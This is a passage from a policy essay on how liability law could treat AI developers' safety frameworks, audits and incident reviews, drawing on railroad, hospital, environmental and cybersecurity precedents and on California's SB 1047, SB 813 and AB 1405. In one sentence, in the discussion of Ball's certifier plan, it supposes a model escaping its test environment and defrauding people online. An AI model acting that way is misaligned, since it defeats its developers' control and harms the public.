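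Few developers could rely on the self-critical analysis privilege when deciding how frankly to write. Foley & Lardner's *Can the Self-Critical Analysis Privilege Protect Sensitive Company Product Evaluations?* describes how American Airlines successfully used it to withhold safety reports it had commissioned from consultants, which former employees wanted for an age discrimination suit. But the Fifth Circuit recounts that a district judge refused to protect pre-accident documents that the federal mine-safety agency had subpoenaed from Kaiser. According to a document in *Jewell v. Polar Tankers Inc. et al*, a dispute over a post-accident report, neither the Supreme Court nor the Ninth Circuit has recognised the privilege.

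Involving lawyers may work better. The Ninth Circuit (2025), over a dissent, applied the attorney-client privilege to meetings of a San Diego sheriff's board that reviewed serious incidents. The department's chief legal adviser represented the whole department, and everyone at the meetings worked for it. A developer could run its incident reviews the same way, but a review held mainly to get legal advice may focus on the company's liability instead of the cause of the failure. Showing the review to an outside evaluator such as METR could also waive the privilege.

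### The patient-safety act

Congress gave hospitals a more dependable protection in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. A hospital sets up a system for collecting and analysing information about errors, and its staff use that system to prepare reports for a patient safety organisation, a federally listed outside body. The reports and the accompanying analysis become privileged, so a patient's lawyer generally can't obtain them or use them as evidence in federal or state court. The outside body compares errors across hospitals and advises on how to prevent them.

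The Act doesn't protect the patient's medical record, other original records, or information that the hospital keeps separately from the system. If a nurse records in a patient's chart that she gave the wrong drug, the patient can still get the chart, but not the hospital's later analysis, prepared for the outside body, of why two similar bottles were on the same shelf.

Litigants have disputed which side of this line a document falls on. Florida law requires hospitals to keep reports of serious incidents, and in 2017 the state's highest court held that a hospital couldn't use the federal Act to withhold them from a patient. A similar dispute would be likely over AI, because SB 53 requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state. California exempts those reports from public records requests, but the exemption doesn't stop an injured person from requesting the developer's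 copy in a lawsuit.

### The railroad rule

The closest model for AI is a rule for railroads, because it protects companies' assessments of their own hazards. In 2008, Congress required the largest railroads, passenger railroads and those with poor safety records to set up programmes to find and reduce risks. It also ordered a study of whether to keep the resulting documents out of damages suits. The US Code's *Study on use of certain reports and surveys* required the study to consider public safety and the legal rights of people injured in railroad accidents.

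The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the industry's safety regulator, hired the law firm Baker Botts, which reported in October 2011 that protection would serve the public interest. According to the agency's *FRA Data Protections* (2018), the firm considered existing laws, public comments and the legal and policy arguments. The firm did not measure whether lawsuits had discouraged railroads from looking for hazards.

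Critics questioned the firm's neutrality, noting that it had represented the Southern Pacific railroad from the late 1800s into the twentieth century. The Federal Railroad Administration said it had found no conflict of interest at the time of the study in *Risk Reduction Program* (2020), its final rule for freight railroads. The firm's own check had found only that it had given one railroad some environmental advice.

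The rule protects information that a freight railroad compiles or collects after 17 February 2021 "solely" to plan, carry out or evaluate its risk programme. An injured person can't obtain that information or put it in evidence in a suit over injury, death or property damage. An expert witness can't base an opinion on it, and a lawyer can't use it to refresh a witness's memory.

Suppose a railroad's analysis finds that a crossing is dangerous, and the railroad builds a barrier there. The rule protects the analysis and the list of possible solutions, but not the barrier's blueprints, contracts or permits. Reports of unsafe crossings also stay available if another regulation requires them. If the railroad gathers several of those reports to look for a pattern, the rule protects the collection but not the individual reports. Injured people can still obtain the types of information they could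 obtain before the rule, even if the railroad now uses that information in its programme.

The rule also doesn't apply when the government enforces the law, and approval of a railroad's plan doesn't establish that its chosen precautions meet the legal standard of care. But the rule does override state disclosure laws in damages suits. Protection for AI developers would probably need a federal statute too, because a California law might not bind a court in Illinois.

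Trial lawyers objected that injured people often have to prove that a railroad knew of a hazard. They also thought the threat of disclosure gave railroads a reason to fix hazards quickly. The Federal Railroad Administration replied that without protection, a hazard analysis would be an "effort-free tool" for plaintiffs, so railroads would be reluctant to look for problems. It said the rule would leave injured people no worse off than if the programme had never existed.

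That comparison favours the railroads. Congress had already required them to analyse their hazards, so injured people's position could also be compared with what it would be if railroads did the analysis and had to disclose it. The regulator would answer that railroads would then do the analysis half-heartedly, which is plausible but unproven. The regulator's cost estimate assumed that the largest freight railroads were already complying with 43 per cent of the rule before the protection existed. Airlines also have to run safety management programmes, but without similar protection from lawsuits. The regulator attributed that difference to the narrower powers Congress had given the aviation agency, which doesn't show that railroads need more protection than airlines do.

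### Environmental audits

Better evidence comes from companies that check whether they are obeying environmental law. In *Environmental Self-Auditing* (2000), Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico treated this as two decisions, whether to look for violations and whether to correct them. A rule that encourages one can discourage the other.

Suppose a company has 100 hidden hazards. Without protection, it finds 60 and fixes 90 per cent of them, or 54, because it fears how a jury would view its records. With protection, it looks harder and finds 80 but fixes only 60 per cent of them, or 48, which leaves the public less safe. Protection improves safety in this example only if the company fixes more than 67.5 per cent of the 80 hazards it finds.

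Pfaff and Sanchirico showed that a regulator could give companies the right incentives both to look for violations and to correct them by making fines depend on how hard a company had looked. Regulators usually can't observe that effort, so their article considers three substitutes: how the regulator discovered the violation, whether the company disclosed it, and what the company did to correct it. A privilege that hides an audit from the regulator would make the last two harder to observe.

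Some states adopted audit privileges in the 1990s. The federal Environmental Protection Agency opposed them and instead reduced fines for companies that found, promptly disclosed and corrected violations. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared violations disclosed under this policy with those the agency found through its usual enforcement. Leniency had encouraged companies to disclose violations, but these were typically minor and more often concerned paperwork than emissions.

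Companies may also disclose violations for strategic reasons. In *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (2007), Sarah Stafford found that hazardous waste facilities that disclosed violations were less likely to be inspected later, and that the benefit was larger for those with poor records. Frequently inspected facilities were also more likely to disclose. A company could therefore disclose a small violation to keep inspectors away from a larger one.

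Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied whether companies that promised to police themselves improved. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010) used records from 1993 to 2003 on industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Those with a history of poor compliance were less likely to follow through. Their later article, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), found that facilities that disclosed violations and committed to self-policing improved their compliance and environmental performance.

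These results support leniency towards companies that disclose problems to a regulator that keeps monitoring them. They are much less informative about keeping documents from injured people, which the EPA's policy didn't do. Companies also chose whether to disclose, so some of the improvement may be due to the kind of company that comes forward.

### What exclusion would cost

An injured person may lose a valid claim if the best evidence of what the company knew is privileged. This would hurt people injured by AI more than most plaintiffs, since their cases are already hard to prove. The public would also learn less about what companies knew, because lawsuits bring that information out. The Ninth Circuit warned in *Dowling* that a broad privilege would make it much harder to show that a manufacturer had fraudulently concealed a health hazard.

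Excluding these documents might also deprive a careful developer of its best defence. Kierans and colleagues argue that thorough records of testing and safety decisions reduce a responsible developer's legal exposure because they help it show due care. They cite research on the nuclear industry, where judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that good documentation of governance can significantly reduce liability and make insurance easier to get. If this is right, developers need less protection, and an exclusion that applied to both sides could leave the careful ones worse off. FindLaw's text of the passenger version of the railroad rule has no exception for a railroad that wants to rely on its own analysis.

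The evidence for this claim comes from analogies with other industries, not from lawsuits against AI developers. Kierans and colleagues also say that developers who acknowledge catastrophic risks and commit to standards strengthen the case for treating those standards as reasonable care. So whether documents help or hurt a developer depends on whether it acted on them. A developer may not know when writing them whether it will. Ramakrishnan's point that test records can prove knowledge of a danger also applies even to a company that meant well.

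### Which AI documents could the law protect?

Reviews of incidents and near misses have the strongest case for being kept out of evidence. Engineers need to say frankly what failed, a lawsuit may already be likely, and other developers could learn from the findings. Railroads offer a useful precedent. Their employees can report close calls confidentially to a system involving NASA, and a team from the railroad, the union and the regulator studies the reports with names removed. The Federal Railroad Administration says NASA has run a similar system for aviation since 1976 with no breaches of confidentiality. Anonymity would be harder to preserve in AI, which has about five leading developers.

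A privilege for AI developers could protect their engineers' opinions and recommendations but still give injured people access to the logs, the model's outputs and the decision to release it. Some courts have distinguished similarly between opinions and facts when applying the self-critical privilege. The regulator would need full access, because otherwise nobody outside the company could tell whether it had fixed the problems it found.

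Test results are a harder case. Protection might persuade a developer to run exploratory tests it would otherwise avoid for fear of the results, but those results are also the clearest evidence of what the developer knew when it released a model. Under a "solely" standard like the railroads', a result would lose at least some of its protection once the company used it to decide on a release or to reassure customers, and developers run many of their tests for those purposes. The law could reasonably protect extra tests done only for a supervised safety programme, if injured people could still get the results behind a release decision.

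A published framework doesn't fit any of these models. Because it is public, it can't meet the Ninth Circuit's confidentiality requirement, and it contains the company's commitments to the public rather than a candid account of its failures. If courts excluded it, jurors would have to judge a developer's care without seeing a document that anyone can read online. A hospital that had relied on a promise of testing might also be unable to prove what the developer had promised. Railroads' risk plans are protected, but the regulator reviews them and they are largely exempt from public disclosure. Giving AI frameworks the same secrecy would remove the public commitment that the protection was meant to encourage.

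## Can a law protect good-faith commitments and still enforce them?

A legislature can protect developers that write ambitious frameworks, while still letting juries see the frameworks, by creating a safe harbour. In the worked example, the safe harbour helped only if the law set a floor under the promise and the company genuinely tried to keep its promise. Legislators then have to decide who sets the floor, who can raise it later, who checks whether a developer has met it, what protection the developer earns and when it loses that protection.

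### Cybersecurity defences in Ohio and Utah

In 2018, Ohio gave businesses a defence against negligence suits over stolen personal data. To use it, a business must have and follow a written cybersecurity programme. The programme must reasonably conform to a recognised framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. How much the programme has to do depends partly on the business's size and resources and on how sensitive the data are.

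An Ohio business can't set its own minimum standard, and it has a year to catch up if NIST revises its framework. Nobody certifies the programme in advance, so the business has to prove after a breach that it qualified. Injured people can't use the law against a business that never tried to qualify. Like Maine's defence for doctors, the law only protects defendants.

But Ohio's wording partly recreates Justice Mitchell's problem. Suppose the recognised framework calls for installing security updates promptly. One business writes "promptly" into its programme, while another writes "within 48 hours" and takes 72. The second business may lose the defence for failing to comply with its own programme, even if it installed the updates sooner than the first. Utah's 2021 law requires only reasonable compliance with the programme, which leaves more room for honest mistakes. Utah also denies the defence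 to a business that knew of a threat, failed to act within a reasonable time and suffered a breach as a result. This condition penalises bad faith, but it also gives businesses some reason not to look for threats.

No published study appears to have tested whether either law improved security. The effect would be hard to measure because a company with customers in fifty states gets limited help from a defence in two of them, and its insurers may demand the same precautions anyway. Several other states have passed similar laws despite the lack of evidence. Florida's governor vetoed a similar bill in 2024, partly because he thought it would encourage companies to do the minimum.

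An AI version would also need an outside framework worth conforming to, but nobody has the kind of experience with AI disasters that NIST had with cyberattacks.

### SB 1047 and the quality of the plan

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, would have let a court judge a developer's safety plan as well as whether the developer followed it. An early version relied more on the state enforcing precautions before anyone was hurt. In July 2024, Anthropic wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that too little was known about good precautions for the state to prescribe them. It wanted the bill to focus on developers that caused a catastrophe, and the quality of a developer's plan to help determine whether it had taken reasonable care.

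Wiener accepted many of the proposed changes, and in August Anthropic told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The final text listed four considerations that were relevant to reasonable care but not conclusive:

- the quality of the developer's safety plan
- how faithfully the developer followed it
- how the plan and its implementation compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models
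- how rigorously the developer investigated and managed the risks

Under this test, a developer that promised two weeks of outside testing and skipped it would do badly on the second consideration. If it had deleted the promise first, it would have followed its plan, but the plan would have been worse. A standard that a developer sets for itself doesn't include this check on the plan's quality. The bill didn't specify how much weight each consideration should get, so a developer couldn't know whether a court would prefer an ambitious plan with one broken promise or a modest plan with none. Only the Attorney General could have sued under the bill, so it would have affected injured people's own suits only indirectly.

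### Ball's licensed certifiers

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) opposed leaving these judgements to juries. He argued that AI is a foundational technology like electricity or the telephone, and that victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company. Negligence also depends on what harm a company could foresee, and almost any harmful use of intelligence is foreseeable. Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow, adds that a verdict may arrive so long after the developer's decision that other companies learn little from it about what care now requires.

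Under Ball's plan, a government commission would license several private bodies to write safety standards and certify developers that met them. Developers could choose whether to join and which body to use, and that body would audit them once a year. In return, nobody could sue a certified developer in tort over harm that other people caused by misusing its models. The developer would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the body withdrew its certificate.

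The protection wouldn't cover the developer's own use of its models. Ball thought OpenAI should face liability if, for example, one of its models escaped from its test environment and defrauded people online. Hugging Face could therefore still have sued over the July 2026 attack. The patient's family in the hospital example would probably have no claim against a certified developer, unless skipping the promised test was grossly negligent.

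Developers would have a reason to choose the most lenient certifier. Ball answers that the commission could revoke a negligent certifier's licence, and every developer it had certified would then lose protection. If companies A and B shared a lax certifier and B caused a disaster, A could lose its protection too, so A should avoid lax certifiers.

The threat of losing protection works only if the loss is large and likely enough. Suppose a strict certifier costs a developer 10 a year more than a lenient one, and losing protection would cost it 500. The developer will choose the lenient certifier unless it thinks that choice adds more than 2 percentage points a year to its chance of losing protection. Disasters are rare, so a lenient certifier could look as good as a strict one for years. There are about five leading developers, so the commission might also hesitate to revoke a licence that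 protected two or three of them.

The law could give certifiers more to lose by making them post a large bond, which they would forfeit for negligent supervision. It could also stop developers from choosing and paying their own auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a similar change with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, in an experiment published in 2013. Under the usual system, factories hired their own environmental auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors made far fewer false reports, and the factories polluted less.

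Anthropic's policy proposals of June 2026 include government or pooled funding for evaluators, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Assigning auditors would reduce competition, which Ball hopes will lead certifiers to discover better ways to supervise AI. But a legislature could let certifiers compete on their methods and still assign the auditors who check the results.

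Ball also offers weaker forms of protection. A law could give full protection only below a limit, such as $500 million of property damage. Above that limit, or in every case, courts could apply a rebuttable presumption that the developer took reasonable care. The injured person could rebut it with enough evidence, much as Susie Quintana could challenge the blood banks' standard. Someone suing for negligence already has to prove carelessness, so the presumption would change less than it seems to. Its effect would depend mainly on how much extra evidence courts required.

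### What California enacted

Fathom sponsored a California bill, SB 813, whose first version was close to Ball's plan. The reward for certification shrank as the bill moved through the legislature.

| Version of SB 813 | Effect on a lawsuit |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Civil immunity for harm from a certified model |
| May 2025 | Rebuttable presumption that a certified developer took reasonable care |
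| June 2026 | No stated protection |
| September 2026, as enacted | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the bill's original immunity. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a developer would have lost this immunity for intentional misconduct. Carelessness, however serious, would apparently not have removed it. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the presumption that replaced the immunity. Plural Policy reports that a developer could have claimed this presumption only if its model was certified at the time of the injury.

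The governor signed SB 813 and a companion bill, AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess AI risks. A verifier may accept market-rate fees from the developer it assesses, but not fees that depend on the result. Developers don't have to hire a verifier. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the Act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

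The Act sets criteria for verifiers but no clear minimum standard for developers. The June 2026 draft would have created a seven-member commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people couldn't have enough expertise in every field that uses AI, and that it was unclear whether the standards would be advice or rules in practice. The enacted version has neither the commission nor the two levels of standards. It requires working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, but doesn't make clear which standards an audit must follow to count in court.

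From 2029, AB 1405 requires auditors to register with the state before they sell or conduct audits of the controls a company needs to comply with California's AI laws. Auditors can't evaluate their own work, and someone who recently held a relevant job at the developer can't audit it for a year. The auditor must report on whether the developer has "implemented and adhered to internal safety standards and protocols" within the audit's scope, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An audit of compliance with SB 53 would therefore have to compare a developer's conduct with its promises.

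The audit report goes to the developer, and the auditor must keep a copy for at least ten years, so an injured person's lawyers might obtain an expert's finding that the developer broke a promise. A developer with a modest framework is less likely to receive such a finding, and neither Act offers an ambitious developer much in return for the added risk. A jury might well have heard about a favourable audit even without SB 813. But the auditor must also suggest how to fix the deficiencies it finds, and the developer could show a jury that it followed the advice.

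### Shields that ask for little, and audits without a shield

Other bills would protect developers more while requiring less of them. The Illinois bill SB 3444 would protect a developer that had published safety and transparency reports from liability for a catastrophe, as long as it hadn't caused the catastrophe intentionally or recklessly. It's easy to check whether a developer has published a report, but publication doesn't guarantee that the developer took reasonable care. A developer that accurately described a weak safety programme could still keep the protection.

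U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would protect developers from some suits over errors made when professionals such as doctors use AI for their clients. The developer would have to publish documentation about the model and keep it up to date. This arrangement makes more sense for professionals than for strangers, because a doctor can read the documentation and decide not to use the model, while the victim of a cyberattack can't. The bill had apparently not passed by mid-November 2026.

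The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that two members of Congress released in June 2026, would instead require large developers to hire a federally licensed verifier twice a year, so it wouldn't need a shield to attract them. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the verifier would assess whether the developer's framework was adequate and whether the developer complied with the Act. Illinois's SB 315 already requires annual audits, but they concentrate on compliance. The auditor must describe any material departure and the reason for it, which could help a court distinguish an honest mistake from a promise the developer never meant to keep.

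### Extra damages

Ramakrishnan suggests several ways to penalise bad conduct instead of protecting good conduct. A court could make a developer pay more than the injured person's losses if it was liable for the injury and hadn't employed competent, independent evaluators to look for that kind of risk. A similar penalty could apply if the developer had failed to discover and disclose the harmful incident. The injured person would keep every ordinary claim, even against a developer that had hired evaluators.

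The extra damages would have to outweigh a developer's reasons for avoiding scrutiny. Suppose evaluators cost 5, and their reports would add 10 to the damages the developer expects to pay. Leaving aside any accidents the evaluators prevent, the developer will hire them only if it expects to pay more than 15 in extra damages for going without. Extra damages mean little to a developer that couldn't pay for a catastrophe anyway. Ramakrishnan therefore suggests that legislatures could make directors and officers personally liable if their company causes a catastrophe without having hired outside evaluators. Directors and officers couldn't pay for all the damage either, but they could lose their own money even if the company was ruined.

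Courts would also have to decide which evaluators count as independent. Ramakrishnan points out that many outside testing organisations employ people from the leading developers, some of whom may still own shares in those companies. The organisations also depend on developers for access to models, so one that criticises a developer harshly may not get access next time unless a statute guarantees it.

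He proposes another change that courts could make without new legislation. If a model behaves in a clearly flawed way, such as encouraging a user to commit suicide, the injured person could put the case to a jury without further proof that the developer was careless. The jury could still find for the developer. This would help people who can't find an expert willing to testify against the industry. It would also make frameworks less important as evidence. An injured person wouldn't need a broken promise to reach the jury, so a developer would gain less by deleting promises from its framework.

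### Judging developers against each other

Under Ramakrishnan's most unusual proposal, a developer already liable for a catastrophe would owe extra damages or a penalty if it hadn't taken a concrete precaution that at least one comparable developer was using and that would plausibly have prevented the harm. In that case, its directors and officers would also be personally liable.

Andrei Shleifer's 1985 article *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* describes a similar way to regulate monopolies. Suppose a regulator pays each hospital the average cost of the same treatment at other, similar hospitals. If the others average 100, a hospital that spends 80 keeps 20, and one that spends 120 loses 20. The hospital's own spending doesn't affect what it receives, so it keeps everything it saves, which avoids the ratchet effect.

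The same principle would fix part of the problem with custom. In the example of five developers that each tested for ten days, cutting a day was profitable because the cut also lowered the industry average. If the court compared a developer only with the other four, cutting a day would add the full 100 to its expected damages. That is more than the 85 it would gain by launching earlier, so it would keep the tenth day.

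Ramakrishnan's rule is stricter because it compares a developer with any one competitor that uses the precaution, not with the average. If four of the five dropped a test, the fifth could keep the others legally exposed by continuing to run it. An agreement to weaken the test would work only if every comparable developer joined.

The rule could also discourage new precautions. Suppose a developer wants to try an expensive test that may turn out to be useless. If two competitors copy it, the developer can no longer drop it without risking extra damages. The developer might therefore not try the test, or might run it secretly so that nobody copies it. If all five developers understand this, each may avoid going first.

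Secrecy could also hurt rivals, because if secret precautions count, a competitor might owe extra damages for omitting one it had never heard of. To prevent this, a legislature could count only precautions that a developer had published some months before the harm. But then a developer that wanted to be free to drop a precaution would have another reason to keep it secret. Allowing developers to drop a new precaution without penalty during a trial period would reduce that incentive.

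Probably no developer takes every precaution its competitors take, as SaferAI's grades suggest, so after a catastrophe an injured person's lawyers could search every competitor's practices for one that might have helped. Requiring the precaution to be concrete and plausibly connected to the harm limits the search, but hindsight makes many precautions look relevant. Shleifer's method also works only if firms are similar or the regulator adjusts for their differences. A developer that publishes its models for download could reasonably object to being compared with one that can monitor every user.

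Ramakrishnan doubts that extra damages could fully overcome developers' reasons not to look for risks or disclose them. He thinks the law must also require developers to investigate and reduce risks before anyone is hurt, and give independent bodies the power to check that they do.

### Simpler rules

Courts and legislatures could also protect ambitious promises without certifiers or special damages. A judge could tell jurors to decide first what reasonable care required. If the developer had met that standard, breaking a stricter promise wouldn't make it negligent. The jury could still consider the promise as evidence, much as juries in Indiana and Michigan already can.

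Treating stricter promises as neutral would also protect a company that never intended to keep them. Such a company might be liable under deception law, but a stranger injured by its model usually can't bring that claim. A statute could therefore limit neutral treatment to developers that tried to keep their promises and recorded their reasons when they departed from them. A record written before the harm would be more convincing than an explanation the developer's lawyers prepared for trial.

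A law could also require developers to label each statement in a framework as binding or aspirational. Anthropic already separates commitments from goals. Developers could then announce ambitious aims without guaranteeing success, and readers could see how much of the framework was binding. But developers might label everything aspirational. To prevent this, the law could require at least one binding commitment on each important topic, such as outside testing or security against theft. Someone would still have to decide whether those commitments were demanding enough.

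A law could require developers to give 30 days' notice before weakening a commitment and keep the old commitment in force until then, whereas SB 53 lets them explain a change afterwards. A developer that had promised two weeks of outside testing could then finish the test sooner than it could withdraw the promise. The law could allow immediate changes when keeping a promise would be dangerous, and developers could strengthen commitments at any time. A notice period might make developers slightly more reluctant to make promises, because they would be harder to withdraw. But a month's wait is a much smaller burden than the accusations of dishonour that Karnofsky described.

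### How the designs compare

| Design | Who sets the floor? | Who checks? | What does a developer earn? | When does it lose out? | Who can raise the floor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio and Utah | Outside bodies such as NIST | A court, after a breach | A defence to negligence claims | It didn't follow its programme or, in Utah, ignored a known threat | The outside bodies |
| SB 1047 | Courts | Auditors, then a court | Favourable evidence | Its plan was poor or it didn't follow the plan | Courts, partly by comparing developers |
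| Ball's plan | Private certifiers | The certifiers | Immunity for misuse by others | Gross negligence, deceit or loss of certification | The certifiers, under a commission |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody, clearly | Voluntary auditors | Relevant evidence | The audit finds problems | Unclear |
| Ramakrishnan's comparison rule | Comparable developers | A court, after a catastrophe | No extra damages | It omitted a rival's precaution | Any comparable developer |

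A developer gains least from promising less when someone else judges the content of its plan, as under SB 1047 and Ohio's law. SB 813 instead lets a developer write a modest framework and ask an auditor to confirm that the developer follows it. Ball's plan would prevent this only if the certifiers' own standards were demanding. Under Ramakrishnan's rule, a developer gains little by deleting a promise, because the court looks at what the developer and its competitors did.

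Vague wording becomes less attractive when the developer has to prove that it qualifies for protection. An Ohio business that promises "appropriate security" will struggle to show that its programme conforms to a detailed framework. Vagueness still helps the developer when the injured person has to prove a broken promise, as in a negligence suit that relies on the developer's own safety framework. Labelling a promise as binding doesn't solve this by itself, because a binding promise to take "appropriate measures" is still vague.

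Coordination is harder to prevent. If courts compare developers' plans, as under SB 1047, developers can look better by weakening their plans together, though a court could still find the shared plan poor. Competitors could also influence certifiers or use SB 813's working groups to press for criteria that suit them all. The state agency makes the final decision about those criteria, which is an important difference from the electrical code vote that the steel producers packed. Under Ramakrishnan's rule, one developer that refuses to join can defeat an agreement, but five developers may each see, without an agreement, that they would gain nothing by introducing an expensive new test.

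The same feature makes his rule the most useful to a developer that wants to burden its rivals. Such a developer could adopt and publish a precaution that only a company with its own servers can use, then wait for the others to copy it or risk extra damages. Smaller and open-weight developers could respond that they are not comparable, but they would have to persuade a court. Ohio's law is safer for small businesses because it takes account of their resources, and they can do without the defence if it costs too much. Ball's plan is also voluntary, and he imagines certifiers with separate standards for open-weight models. A large developer could still benefit if only companies of its size could afford certification, since its smaller competitors would then face lawsuits from which certification protected it.
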